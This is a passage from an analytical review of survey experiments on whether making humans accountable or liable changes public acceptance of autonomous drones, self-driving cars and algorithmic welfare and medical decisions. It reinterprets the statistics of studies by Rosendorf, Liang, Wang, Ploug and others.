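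If an accountability statement won over one American in twenty, that would matter a good deal to a defence ministry, but this experiment would usually have failed to detect the effect. If the true effect were the 2.5 points observed, a study of this size would detect it about one time in ten. Detecting it reliably would take roughly 3,000 people in each group.

The data rule out an effect of accountability anywhere near as large as that of accuracy. The top of the confidence interval is 10 points, about a fifth of the 48-point effect of learning that the remote-controlled drone was modestly riskier. The experiment is therefore good evidence that making an officer answer for autonomous weapons would not be enough for the public to embrace them, but weak evidence on whether accountability helps a little.

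In a separate survey of 1,037 Americans, Rosendorf and colleagues randomly assigned people to the control version, the equal-risk version or the equal-risk version with the accountability statement. They again found no significant effect with this larger sample. If the groups were equal, each had about 346 people, and the minimum detectable effect falls to about 7 points if the starting share was again near 14 per cent. A 3-point effect would still probably go undetected.

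Low initial support for the autonomous drone also makes any effect of the accountability statement harder to detect. When 86 per cent of people choose the pilot, most of them are probably far from changing their minds, so a statement that makes them slightly more comfortable with the machine will not show up in a yes-or-no choice. Many more people should be close to undecided if they already know that the autonomous drone makes fewer mistakes. The same odds ratio of 1.22 that raises the share choosing the autonomous drone from 14 per cent to 16 would raise it from 62 per cent to 67. No group in the experiment read the accountability statement together with a lower risk for the autonomous drone, although that is when a government would most plausibly propose such weapons.

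### Why the statement may have made no difference

Rosendorf and colleagues offer three explanations for the null result. The statement may have done too little to reassure people who worried about responsibility. Respondents may have already assumed that somebody would be held responsible, and so learned nothing from the statement. Or they may have thought it would be equally hard to hold someone accountable whichever drone the commander used, so responsibility gave them no reason to prefer one drone to the other.

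The statement may have been too weak. As the researchers describe it, it mentions no trial, dismissal or particular officer. It covers only *unlawful* killings, and under command responsibility an officer who took reasonable precautions may have done nothing unlawful even if civilians died. Respondents who expect armies to excuse their own officers would have found little in it to change their minds.

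It is also unclear how many people took the statement in. The manipulation check asked about the percentage risk in the scenario, not accountability, so it cannot identify respondents who missed the part about the officers. The second survey, in which people compared the two drones after reading one of the three versions, provides some indirect evidence. Those who had read the accountability statement were no less likely than others to think it harder to establish accountability for the autonomous drone. The statement therefore appears not to have changed beliefs about accountability, the first step towards affecting acceptance.

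But that result can be read another way, because the officers would answer for unlawful killings in the strike whichever drone the commander sent. Someone who fully believed the statement would expect more accountability with either drone, and might think the difference between the two was unchanged. The comparative question cannot distinguish this person from one who ignored the statement.

The main test is also weaker because the statement about accountability covers both drones. If it makes both more acceptable by the same amount, it won't change which one people choose. It could favour the autonomous drone only among people who had thought that its use, in particular, would go unpunished. A sharper version would apply only to the autonomous drone, for example by saying that any officer who launches one will stand trial for the civilians it unlawfully kills.

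In a survey of 1,037 people comparing two drones, 57 per cent thought legal accountability would be harder to establish for the autonomous one. Their answers about moral responsibility were statistically indistinguishable from this, so respondents do not seem to have separated law from morality very much. The survey did not ask how likely it was that anyone would be held accountable at all, so it does not show that people expected nobody to answer for an autonomous strike. A respondent could expect a slower inquiry with more lawyers and still assume that a general would lose his job.

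Some people would not change their minds after reading any such statement. Rosendorf and colleagues note that concern about responsibility may be about liability, which rules can settle, or about justice. Someone who shares Sparrow's view that it is unfair to punish an officer for a machine's decision is unlikely to become more accepting of the machine after reading that an officer will be punished.

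### Two messages in one statement

The accountability statement combined a duty of care, which required officers to minimise the risk to civilians, with a threat of punishment for unlawful deaths. People could value one without the other. The duty concerns what happens before the strike and may lead a reader to expect fewer civilian deaths, while the threat concerns what happens afterwards.

If the statement had raised acceptance, the experiment could not have shown which part of it was responsible. Respondents might have liked the idea of careful officers and been indifferent to punishment. The equal-risk figures reduce this problem but don't remove it, because respondents may treat figures from previous operations as a baseline that careful officers will improve on. McDonald and Walsh had a similar problem with drones and ground troops, where people drew conclusions about the conflict from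 the choice of weapon.

The statement had no detectable effect, possibly because its two halves pulled in opposite directions. Reading that officers will answer for unlawful killings also reminds people that such killings happen, which may put off as many people as the duty of care reassures. There is no direct evidence that this occurred. An experiment could test this with four groups that read about the duty of care, officers answering for unlawful killings, both, or neither.

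### Beliefs that went with the choice, and beliefs that did not

The second survey also allows a test that does not depend on the statement. People who found accountability harder to establish for the autonomous drone were about as likely to choose it as other people were. The odds ratio was 0.991 for legal accountability (p = 0.92) and 0.979 for moral responsibility (p = 0.81), where 1 means no relationship.

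These estimates are fairly precise. The p-value for legal accountability implies a confidence interval from about 0.83 to 1.18 for each step on the five-point scale. If the chance of choosing the autonomous drone starts at 14 per cent, a one-step difference in belief would be associated with a change of at most about 2 percentage points.

The researchers did not assign these beliefs at random, but the most likely distortion would have made accountability look more important than it is. People who distrust machines in general should be more inclined both to say that nobody will answer for a machine's mistakes and to want a pilot. That would produce a relationship between the two answers even if accountability played no part in the choice, but there was no such relationship.

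Beliefs about accuracy behaved quite differently. In another supplementary survey, 300 Americans read the control version and estimated how likely each drone was to misidentify its target. On average they put the risk at around 55 per cent for the autonomous drone and 37 per cent for the remote-controlled one. Each percentage point in the autonomous drone's favour went with 3.6 per cent higher odds of choosing it. Removing the whole 18-point difference should therefore multiply the odds by

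1.036¹⁸ ≈ 1.9

In the main experiment, respondents who read that the risks were equal had odds 2.0 times those of the control group. It is encouraging that a correlation in one sample matched an experiment in another, but the match may be partly luck. The doubling was no longer significant when the researchers weighted the sample or dropped people who had failed the manipulation check.

Respondents' written explanations support the same conclusion. Asked to explain their choice, only 8 of the 216 people in the control group mentioned responsibility. Most of those who preferred the remote-controlled drone worried about mistakes. One wrote, "I don't believe AI is advanced enough to properly distinguish between targets yet." Others thought that a person should make the decision to kill. Written answers capture what comes to mind first, and people can care about something without thinking to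 mention it, so this count cannot settle the question alone. It does suggest that accountability is much less prominent for ordinary people than it is in the campaign against these weapons.

When the researchers analysed eight beliefs about the drones together, three predicted the choice. People leaned towards the autonomous drone if they thought it less likely to hit civilians, more likely to accomplish the mission, or a more ethical way to kill. The analysis covered only about 160 people from the control version, too few to rule out a modest role for the other five beliefs.

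One concern that was related to people's choice of drone was human dignity, which a statement about accountability cannot address. A month after the main experiment, 836 of the original respondents rated their agreement that even terrorists deserve dignity and that only humans should be allowed to kill humans. They also judged a proposal to let an autonomous machine execute prisoners. People who scored higher on these questions were less likely to choose the autonomous drone. The relationship was no longer significant among respondents who had read that the remote-controlled drone was riskier, so many people seem willing to set this objection aside to save civilians. The relationship was also weaker in the weighted sample, possibly because fewer young people came back for the second round.

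### Blame after a strike has killed civilians

*Algorithmic Aversion?* measured a choice that respondents made before anyone in the scenario had died. Several other experiments describe deaths and then measure whom respondents blame, which is relevant to whether respondents already expected officers to be held responsible.

James Igoe Walsh's *Political Accountability and Autonomous Weapons* (2015), an early survey experiment, measured whom people hold accountable when an autonomous weapon fails. Because accountability was the outcome and not the treatment, the experiment does not show whether the prospect of punishment would make people more willing to accept the weapon before any failure.

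Before they studied choice, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka studied blame in *Autonomous weapons and ethical judgments* (2022). Americans read about a military strike that killed civilians, in versions that varied how autonomous the weapon was. The more autonomous the weapon, the less respondents approved of the strike and the less ethical they found it, but they blamed the commanders and operators just as much.

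Approval fell while the humans' share of blame stayed the same, so a shortage of people to blame cannot have caused the fall. This counts against the theory that the public rejects autonomous weapons because no human is left to blame. A defender of the theory could answer that respondents may blame a commander but still expect him to escape trial, and that this expectation might lower approval. The survey of 1,037 people is evidence against that reply, because respondents who thought legal accountability harder to establish were just as willing as others to choose the autonomous drone.

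Newer experiments have produced conflicting results about blame. *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) reports three survey experiments on a representative sample of the US public that varied how much control a human or a machine had. When a mistake killed civilians, respondents blamed the drone's operator less as the machine's autonomy increased. Autonomy made little difference to how reliable people thought the system was, but as it increased, they had less interpersonal trust in the system, the kind one person places in another.

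McManus, Mesick and Rutchick, in *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm*, similarly found that people blamed soldiers who handed their duties to an autonomous robot less than soldiers who caused the same harm themselves. As the humans became less involved, blame moved to other parties. By contrast, a University of Houston thesis, *Public Perception, Approval of and Blame Attribution in Using Military Drones*, concluded that the public tends to blame the humans involved for civilian deaths at every level of automation.

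The findings may disagree partly because the researchers asked about people in different roles. An operator makes fewer decisions as the machine takes over, so it seems reasonable to blame the operator less. A commander still decides whether to send the weapon. Blame could therefore decrease for operators but not for commanders, which would fit Schulzke's view that responsibility moves up the hierarchy. This cannot be the full explanation, because the 2022 experiment found that blame stayed constant for operators as well as commanders. The scenarios also differed in other ways, and no one has yet put both sets of questions to the same respondents.

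If Zwald and colleagues are right that people blame operators less as the machine takes over, a statement that the operator will answer for an autonomous weapon may strike people as unfair. A statement that the commander will answer might fit what people already think, and so change very little. Testing this would mean randomly varying which officer has to answer, then measuring both blame and the choice of weapon. In *Mind over Metal*, their later experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues instead varied the risk of hitting the wrong target and the type of enemy.

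## Making the driver or the manufacturer liable for a self-driving car

Liability rules for self-driving cars seem more likely to change acceptance than a statement that army officers will answer for unlawful deaths from drone strikes. Unlike Americans who read about a drone strike in a survey, someone who buys a self-driving car may have to pay for the people it injures, so a liability rule can affect the buyer's finances as well as their sense of fairness.

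Few experiments vary the liability rule and measure whether people would buy or ride in the car. The best evidence comes from a stated-choice study in China, a kind of conjoint experiment in which people choose between described products with prices attached. Another Chinese experiment, which researchers have analysed twice, varied who had to pay after a fatal crash. Most other evidence comes from asking people directly.

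### Who could have to pay

When a self-driving car injures someone, the law could make the driver or owner pay, usually through their insurance, or make the manufacturer pay, typically if the victim can show that the car was defective. Alternatively, an insurer could pay the victim at once and then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, or a state fund could compensate victims without anyone having to prove fault. Bertolini and Riccaboni (2020) argue that European law should stop relying on complex litigation to divide liability exactly, and that a simpler approach would help automated cars spread.

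In Great Britain, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer pay first if a car causes an accident while driving itself. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals mainly with criminal responsibility. It protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for how the car drives itself and makes a company answer for the driving instead. The government said in 2025 that it planned to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027. In the European Union, a new product liability directive treats software as a product and covers products that firms put on the market after 9 December 2026. American states mostly apply their ordinary rules on negligence and defective products. Roussou, Kontaxi and colleagues compare the EU, the United States and China in *Comparative Analysis of Liability Frameworks for Automated Vehicles*, and call the allocation of liability an unresolved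 challenge that will affect adoption and price.

In most countries, people who use the driver-assistance systems already on sale still count as drivers and are responsible for the car. So respondents who read that "the driver is liable" are often reading about the current situation.

### How a liability rule could change demand

The simplest reason to care about liability is the expected cost. Suppose a self-driving car has a 1 per cent chance, over the years its buyer owns it, of causing an injury that costs 500,000 yuan to compensate. The expected cost is

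0.01 × 500,000 = 5,000 yuan

A liable buyer bears this cost directly or through insurance premiums. If the manufacturer is liable, the buyer saves 5,000 yuan, but the manufacturer will probably raise the price to cover its new expense. The rule then makes the car more attractive only to buyers who would pay more than the price increase to avoid the risk, perhaps because they dread a lawsuit. An experiment that changes the liability rule but not the price therefore probably overstates how much a real rule would increase sales.

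Who is liable could also affect how safe the car seems. A manufacturer's offer to pay for every crash, like the night bus director's promise, suggests that the company is confident in the car, which breaks information equivalence.

Some people object to the lack of accountability itself. *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)* collects San Francisco residents' complaints about driverless taxis (2023). One wrote, "Robotaxis are effectively above the law." Another complained that nobody is punished when such a car kills someone, whereas "at least a drunk driver will be charged with a crime." Making the company compensate victims would not satisfy the second resident, who was asking for punishment.

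In *Not in Control, but Liable?*, Zhai, Wang and Liu (2024) ran seven experiments with 2,668 participants, including people from China and South Korea. Participants held the owner of a driverless car, or a passenger in a driverless taxi, more responsible for a pedestrian's injury than a passenger in an ordinary taxi, although none of the three had been driving. People who think this way may not find it unfair to make owners pay.

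### What Chinese car buyers would pay to avoid liability

Liang, Qian and colleagues give the clearest estimate of what liability is worth to buyers in *The Effects of Risk Preferences on Consumers' Reference-Dependent Choices for Autonomous Vehicles*. They surveyed people in August and September 2022 in Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou, Chongqing and Changsha, all cities where companies were testing automated cars. Each of the 910 respondents whose answers they kept made six choices between buying an ordinary car, buying a self-driving car and using a shared self-driving car.

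The descriptions varied in nine features, including purchase price, running cost, data security and whether the user was liable for crashes. Users of the ordinary car were always liable. From the 5,460 choices, the researchers estimated how much more people would pay for a self-driving car that was better in one respect:

| Improvement to the self-driving car | Extra purchase price (yuan) | 95% confidence interval |
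|---|---|---|
| The user is not liable for crashes | 28,300 | 18,300 to 38,300 |
| Better security for personal data | 30,100 | 23,400 to 36,800 |
| The user can work, play or sleep on the way | 29,300 | 18,100 to 40,500 |
| Running costs rise by 1,000 yuan a year less | 3,500 | 1,500 to 5,500 |
| One minute less to walk after parking | 3,400 | 200 to 6,600 |

Respondents valued avoiding liability about as much as better data security or being able to sleep on the way to work. For buyers in the middle price class, where the ordinary car cost 150,000 yuan, it was worth about 19 per cent of the price.

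The model also gives the effect on choices. Its coefficient for user liability is −0.283, so lifting liability multiplies the odds of choosing the self-driving car by

e^0.283 ≈ 1.33

A respondent who would otherwise choose the self-driving car 40 per cent of the time would then choose it about 47 per cent of the time. If the self-driving car cost 45,000 yuan (30 per cent) more than the 150,000-yuan ordinary car, the same respondent's chance of choosing it would fall from 40 to about 30 per cent. Liability therefore affects the choices, but less than a price premium that buyers of new technology might well face.

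The estimate in yuan is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. Liang and colleagues fitted three models, and user liability put people off in all of them. But the simplest model, which fits the data worst, has such a small price coefficient that the same calculation gives roughly 90,000 yuan. The preferred model is more realistic because it treats extra costs and savings relative to an ordinary car separately, and respondents reacted to extra running costs but hardly at all to savings.

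It is not clear why respondents would pay to escape liability. Spread over ten years, 28,300 yuan is 2,830 yuan a year, about 7 per cent of the study's figure of 40,000 yuan for the yearly running cost of a mid-priced ordinary car. Worry about money alone could plausibly explain that amount. But the descriptions included no crash rate, so respondents could have inferred that a car whose user was not liable crashed less often. They also were not told who would pay instead, so anyone who imagined the manufacturer paying was judging a different rule from someone who imagined victims going without compensation.

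For the shared car, respondents would pay an extra 0.85 yuan per kilometre to avoid liability, on top of fares of 2 to 3 yuan. They would pay about the same to cut their wait by nine minutes. The estimate is hard to apply because taxi passengers do not normally pay for their driver's crashes, and few people would expect them to.

The sample leaned towards likely early buyers. Seventy-eight per cent had at least a bachelor's degree and 89 per cent lived in a household with a car. The researchers also dropped 832 of the 1,742 participants for invalid answers, and the careful respondents who remained may notice a row about liability more than ordinary buyers would.

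Because the study left out crash risk, it cannot show whether liability matters more or less than safety. Research on safety suggests that crashes matter a great deal to people. Huang and colleagues (2020) describe an earlier stated-choice study in which respondents gave a death from an automated car's software bug about four times the weight of a death from a conventional car, and a death from hacking 5.5 times the weight. By that measure, respondents would consider automated cars an improvement only if software bugs killed fewer than about a quarter as many people as conventional cars do. A choice experiment that varied crash rates and liability together would show how far a promise to pay could offset concern about such deaths.

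### When people think the wrong party is paying

Liu, Du and Li (2021), in *Psychological consequences of legal responsibility misattribution associated with automated vehicles*, described a fictional crash in which the driver was distracted and the automated system malfunctioned. They based it on a March 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which a self-driving Uber test car with a human operator in the driver's seat killed a pedestrian.

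The 1,524 participants, in China, first said how they would divide liability between the driver and the manufacturer, choosing from five options that ranged from the driver bearing all of it to the driver bearing none. They then read the local authority's ruling, which the researchers had drawn at random from the same five options. Finally, they rated the ruling's fairness, their trust in automated cars and their intention to buy one.

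Slightly more than half wanted the driver to bear all or most of the liability. Participants reacted worse when the authority's ruling put more or less liability on the driver than they preferred, especially when it put more. Paschalidis, Zhai, Guo and colleagues (2023) appear to have analysed the same respondents. They found that intention to buy fell when the driver had to bear more than the respondent preferred, but did not change significantly when the driver had to bear less.

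The second finding does not fit the idea that buyers simply want someone else to pay, since a lenient ruling should then have made the car more attractive. The Chinese choice study, in which respondents valued exemption at 28,300 yuan, seems to support that idea, but those respondents were thinking about their own future crashes in general. Participants in the crash experiment were judging a particular driver who had not been paying attention. Letting him off may have seemed unfair enough to cancel out any relief that they would not have to pay themselves.

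The researchers randomised the ruling but not the gap between the ruling and the participant's preference, which weakens the analysis. Participants who wanted the driver to bear everything could not read a ruling that was harsher on the driver than they wanted, while those who wanted the driver to bear nothing had a four in five chance of reading one. The people who found the ruling too harsh on the driver were therefore mostly people who already wanted the manufacturer to pay, and they may have felt differently about automated cars from the start. Comparing intention to buy across the five rulings among people with the same preference would avoid this problem.

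Paschalidis and colleagues also report that harsh rulings lowered intention to buy by reducing trust, increasing negative feelings and making the crash less acceptable. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the effect of the ruling itself, because the study did not randomise trust or feelings.

A government is unlikely to find a rule that everyone thinks is fair. In a 2022 American survey by the insurance marketplace Policygenius, respondents split evenly over whether the driver or the manufacturer should be responsible if a car crashed while its self-driving features were in control (Insurance Journal, 2022).

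### The 35 per cent who say they would not buy

In a consumer survey covered by The Shop, a trade magazine, 35 per cent of people said they would not buy a vehicle with self-driving features if the driver were liable. Another 20 per cent said it would make no difference. When asked about cars that already have these features, 41 per cent said they would rarely or never use them if doing so made the driver liable.

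Some of the 35 per cent who would refuse to buy a self-driving car if the driver were liable would not buy one under any rule, so the figure overstates how many customers manufacturers would lose because of driver liability. The effect of driver liability is the difference between that share and the share who would refuse if someone else were liable. If 28 per cent would refuse a car whose manufacturer was liable, the effect would be 7 percentage points. General reluctance is common enough to matter. In a 2014 American survey described by Brookings (2014), about 55 per cent would not pay any more for self-driving technology, and in YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, 73 per cent of Britons were uneasy about driverless cars.

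The question also focuses only on liability, while a real buyer would weigh it against the price, the car's safety record and the pleasure of not having to drive. Many respondents may have answered "I wouldn't buy it" to protest that driver liability is unfair, which is easy to do in a survey.

The answers about use are even harder to believe, because drivers are generally liable already when they use today's assistance systems, and they still use them. More of the survey's respondents expected the maker of the software or hardware to be liable than any other party, so the question presented the usual rule, that the driver is liable, as unwelcome news.

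Earlier polls found widespread worry about liability. Brookings reported that 77 per cent of Americans were moderately or very concerned about drivers' legal liability. In a 2020 American Automobile Association poll reported by AASHTO Journal, 57 per cent wanted a clear understanding of who would be legally responsible after a crash. People who want this clarity may still be willing to buy a self-driving car without it.

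### What manufacturers promise and advertise

Volvo said in 2015 that it would take responsibility if its self-driving cars crashed, and Audi made a similar commitment in 2017. Researchers do not seem to have tested the effect of such a pledge by showing it to only some potential buyers. A pledge might increase acceptance more than an equivalent law, because it also suggests that the company trusts its car. A company that accepts responsibility after a crash signals to the public both that victims will receive compensation and that the car was probably at fault.

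Advertising can lead people to put more blame on the manufacturer. Stewart (2026), in *Acceptance of Self-Driving Vehicles in the United States*, asked American participants whom they would blame for crashes and other incidents, and how manufacturers' claims would affect their answer. Most were primarily inclined to blame the driver, but a majority put additional blame on the manufacturer when it claimed that the car did not need human oversight.

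That shift seems reasonable, since a company that tells drivers they need not watch the road has less right to complain when they don't. In another of Stewart's experiments, participants supervising an automated system noticed an average of only 15 per cent of the errors the researchers had introduced. A rule that makes drivers liable for failing to catch the car's mistakes may therefore require something most people cannot do.

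The same claims could hurt a company in court. Marchant and Bazzi (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability*, discuss how manufacturers' secrecy, deception and overstatements of safety could affect the way juries treat them. A company might sell more cars by claiming that nobody needs to supervise them, but also have to pay more in damages when one crashes.

People may hold manufacturers liable even when the other driver caused the crash. In *Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues presented participants with accidents in which the automated car was not at fault. Participants still judged its maker more liable than the maker or the driver of an ordinary car in the same position. The researchers attribute this to the attention an automated car attracts, which leads people to imagine more readily what it could have done to avoid the crash.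 A manufacturer's pledge to pay whenever its car is at fault would not cover these cases, and customers may think it should. However, the study measured judgments of liability, and someone who thinks a company should pay may still want to ride in its cars.

### A large Korean trial still without published results

Yeojoon Cho and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger experiment on how people assign liability, which finished in March 2026. It is registered with the American Economic Association as trial 17422, *Understanding Attitudes toward Autonomous Vehicle in Tort Liability*. They recruited 6,200 adults in South Korea, each of whom acted as a mock judge in six traffic accidents. Participants divided fault between the two parties on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent and set damages for pain and suffering in cases with economic losses of 30 million won. The accidents varied in whether the defendant's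 car was human-driven or autonomous, whether an autonomous car had better safety technology, and how much the victim was at fault.

Before the cases, 4,200 of the participants watched a short video. Half saw one about how civil lawsuits work, and half saw one about how liability encourages people and firms to invest in safety. If the safety video changed how harshly people treated autonomous cars, it would suggest that they react partly to what they think liability is for. Half of each group also answered questions about preventing accidents, because the video alone had made no difference in a pilot study with 300 people.

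The November 2025 pilot found some bias against autonomous cars in judgments of fault but none in damages. The registry entry, last updated on 31 March 2026, lists no paper and no public data from the main study. The remaining 2,000 participants read the same cases without legal language, which could show whether that language changes people's judgments. The researchers recruited them separately in March 2026 instead of assigning them at random, so differences between the samples could also explain any gap. The trial's main outcomes are fault and damages, so even clear results would not show whether people want the cars.

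### Ambulance crews who expect to answer for the crash

People in a self-driving vehicle may think they should be held responsible for it, even when they would rather not ride in it. In *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions*, Yamazoe and Yamaguchi surveyed 34 staff at one fire station in Himeji, Japan. The staff imagined working in an ambulance that drove itself and did not require them to touch the wheel or pedals, and answered the same questions about routine trips and emergency runs.

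Emergency driving made the ambulance less acceptable to staff. They trusted it less, were less willing to ride in it, thought it less useful for safety and felt more anxious. Their views on responsibility hardly changed. For a crash on a routine trip, 21 of the 34 held the crew primarily responsible, eight the driving system or its manufacturer, and five the fire department. For a crash on an emergency run, 19 held the crew primarily responsible, nine the system or its manufacturer, and six the fire department. Thirty people named the same party both times, and 26 of them gave it the same share of responsibility.

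Something other than responsibility must therefore have lowered acceptance. Possible reasons appear in the written comments, where nineteen people expressed distrust or anxiety, ten mentioned the difficulty of emergency driving and nine doubted the system's abilities. Only four raised the driver's or crew's responsibility. But the survey did not vary who would be liable, so it cannot show that a different liability rule would leave acceptance unchanged. One participant would refuse to let a vehicle drive itself if its driver might be held responsible for the crashes.

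The sample is also tiny, and each question about routine trips came just before the matching one about emergencies, which may have led people to repeat their answers on responsibility. The result is still informative because most of these professionals blamed the crew for an ambulance the crew was not driving. They may see answering for what happens on board as part of their job, and telling them that the manufacturer will pay would not necessarily relieve them of that.

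## Naming who answers for an algorithm's decision

The Himeji ambulance crews expected to answer for a vehicle they would be riding in. But people whose welfare payment, job application or diagnosis depends on an algorithm may never see it, and someone else chose to use it. In these cases, an accountability statement could name the official who signs off the decision, the company that wrote the program, or the doctor who treats the patient.

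Acceptance also means something different here because people don't buy welfare algorithms for personal use. Researchers instead ask whether people consider a decision legitimate, whether they would comply with it, or which of several systems they would prefer.

### Fairness, trust, legitimacy and use

Suppose a council uses a program to calculate housing benefit. Claimants who call the calculation unfair are judging how the council reached a decision, while those who trust the program expect it to get the next decision right. Legitimacy is the belief that the council is entitled to decide in this way, which claimants can hold even when they dislike a decision. Willingness to use the program is also distinct, because claimants who find it unfair may still apply through it if they have no other way to get the benefit.

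An accountability statement could change one attitude toward an algorithm without changing others. If a council names an official to hear complaints about the algorithm's decisions, claimants may find the arrangement more legitimate and still expect the algorithm to make as many mistakes as before.

*When artificial intelligence meets accountability* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) varied who would have to explain a welfare decision in China. *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Ploug, Sundby and colleagues, 2021) asked Danes to choose between medical systems that differed in whether a physician or the system was responsible. In the United States, *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, 2024) measured blame for a judge who had taken advice from an algorithm, and the RAND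 report *Assessing and Suing an Algorithm* (Treyger, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) compared algorithms with people as decision-makers. Neither American study varied who would answer for the decision.

| Study | Sample | What respondents judged | Measure of acceptance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 978 people in China, published 2025 | Fairness, trust and acceptance, which together stood for legitimacy | Yes, a rating |
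| Ploug and colleagues | 1,027 Danes, published 2021 | Which medical system they preferred | Yes, a choice between systems |
| Ozer and colleagues | 2,765 Americans in 2021 and 1,423 in 2022 | Blame for the judge | No, only blame and willingness to vote for the judge |
| Treyger and colleagues | 5,000 Americans, published 2023 | Fairness and likelihood of legal action | No |

### Officials, developers and the program itself

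Political scientists often define accountability as a relationship in which one party has to explain its conduct and the other can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences. Wang and colleagues varied both sides of this relationship.

Respondents imagined that they were about to receive a welfare subsidy. A program made by a private company would calculate the amount, and staff at the city's social security bureau would confirm it. The scenario varied whether a supervisory group of political leaders, experts or citizens would oversee the process, and whether that group would hold the bureau's operators, the program's developers or the AI system itself accountable for mistakes. Each respondent read three of the nine versions, chosen at random, and rated fairness, acceptance and trust on seven-point scales after each one.

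Respondents gave the highest ratings when the bureau's operators had to answer and the lowest when the AI system did. On the trust scale, Wang and colleagues report a lead of 0.099 points for humans over the AI system and of 0.298 points for operators over developers. The 0.099 must be the developers' lead alone, since the reported ranking would otherwise be impossible. The operators' lead over the AI system is then

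0.099 + 0.298 ≈ 0.4 points

The results for acceptance and fairness were similar, except that developers did no better than the AI system on fairness.

These effects are small. Cohen's d, the difference in standard deviations, was 0.028 for naming humans rather than the AI system and 0.146 for naming operators rather than developers, both below the 0.2 that researchers conventionally call small. Wang and colleagues suggest that their results are a lower bound because nothing goes wrong in the scenario, and people demand accountability more strongly after a failure. That is plausible, but an error could also put people off the system so much that it no longer matters who answers for it.

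Unlike most experiments on this subject, this one has bureau staff confirm the amount in every version, so differences in the ratings cannot come from whether a human was involved. Respondents may still have inferred that staff who have to answer for mistakes will check the figures more carefully.

But no version left accountability out, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether naming anyone is better than naming no one. It mainly shows which party it is better to name. The versions that hold the AI system accountable come closest to a control group, because a program cannot lose its job or feel ashamed. If respondents took those versions to mean that no one was accountable, holding a human accountable raises trust by up to 0.4 points on a seven-point scale.

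The sample probably makes the effect look larger than it is. After reading each scenario, respondents had to identify who would answer for the decision and to whom, and the researchers dropped the 578 who failed, more than a third of the 1,672 recruited. Citizens who receive a letter about their subsidy may overlook this information. Participants also needed a basic understanding of AI, and their average age was 30.5.

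Who supervised mattered about as much as who had to answer for the decision. Trust was 0.117 points higher when citizens supervised than when political leaders did, and 0.183 points higher than when experts did. Wang and colleagues had expected trust to be highest with experts. They suggest that Chinese respondents associate experts with the government and doubt that experts would look after ordinary people's interests. Trust was highest under citizen supervision no matter who had to answer, though political leaders came close when they supervised developers. Many accountability statements, including the one in the American drone experiment, omit who supervises.

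### When the doctor is responsible

Ploug and colleagues found a much larger effect. They showed each respondent 12 sets of three medical AI systems, and respondents picked the one they preferred or "None of these". The systems varied in six features, which the researchers had drawn from the literature and two focus groups. The conjoint analysis gave every version of a feature a utility, a number that is higher the more it attracts people:

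| Feature | Most attractive version | Least attractive version | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Physician responsible for the decision (1.900) | System responsible (−1.900) | 46.8% |
| Explanation | As explainable as a physician's decision (1.106) | No explanation (−0.836) | 27.3% |
| Discrimination | Tested for bias (0.602) | Not tested (−0.602) | 14.8% |
| Performance | Significantly better than a physician (0.267) | As good as a physician (−0.319) | 6.6% |
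| Type of decision | Diagnosis (0.123) | Treatment planning (−0.123) | 3.0% |
| Severity | Only less severe disease (0.060) | All disease (−0.060) | 1.5% |

In this kind of model, the odds of choosing one system over another are e raised to the difference between their utilities. For two systems that differ only in who is responsible, the odds in favour of the physician are

e^(1.900 + 1.900) = e^3.8 ≈ 45

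A respondent with average preferences would thus choose the system with a responsible physician about 98 per cent of the time. If the systems differed only in performance, the odds in favour of the better one would be about 1.8 to 1. Real respondents' preferences vary, so their choices would be less lopsided, but this is still by far the largest result on accountability.

The percentages depend on which options the researchers included. The options for who was responsible ranged from a physician to a machine, but even the worst AI performed as well as a physician. Ploug and colleagues say that including systems worse than a physician would probably have changed the weight given to performance. They left such systems out because they did not expect hospitals to adopt them.

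It is also unclear what respondents thought "system responsible for decision" meant. A program cannot pay damages or lose a medical licence, so some may have thought nobody would answer for a mistake. Others may have thought the program would decide without a doctor reviewing the result. The article calls the feature "responsibility for the final decision", which covers both making the decision and answering for it. The 46.8 per cent therefore combines accountability with a preference for human involvement. Researchers could separate the two by having a doctor decide in every version and varying whether the doctor, the hospital or the manufacturer compensates the patient for an error.

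Danes want a human to be responsible for decisions outside hospitals too. *Population preferences for AI system features across eight different decision-making contexts* (Holm and Ploug, 2023) reports a December 2021 survey that asked 643 Danes how far they agreed that it was important for a human to be responsible for various decisions. On a scale where 1 means complete agreement, the averages ran from 1.36 for medical diagnosis to 1.90 for parking tickets, with early retirement pensions at 1.61 and consumer loans at 1.76. Among the five safeguards in the survey, human responsibility ranked first in importance for diagnosis and last for parking tickets.

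Respondents could agree that a safeguard matters without giving anything up, and most completely agreed with nearly everything on the list. Because the survey did not randomly vary anything, it does not show that anyone would reject an AI system that lacked a responsible human.

A newer conjoint experiment, *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2025), repeats the Danish ranking in Singapore. Responsibility was again the most important feature, this time among 596 members of the public. But both experiments used the same mix of features, so they may share an ambiguity about what a responsible system is.

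Responsibility has ranked lower in other studies. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies*, reviewed 27 studies that used choice experiments on medical AI. Effectiveness was the most important feature in 17 of the 30 applications covered. By their classification, only five studies included responsibility. It ranked first in the studies from Denmark and Singapore, while effectiveness ranked first in the other three, which surveyed Chinese patients and two groups of Australians.

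Even a count of five may be too high. One of the Australian studies, *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, varied the AI's role, accuracy, sovereignty, representativeness and privacy, and the waiting time for results, but not who answers for a missed cancer.

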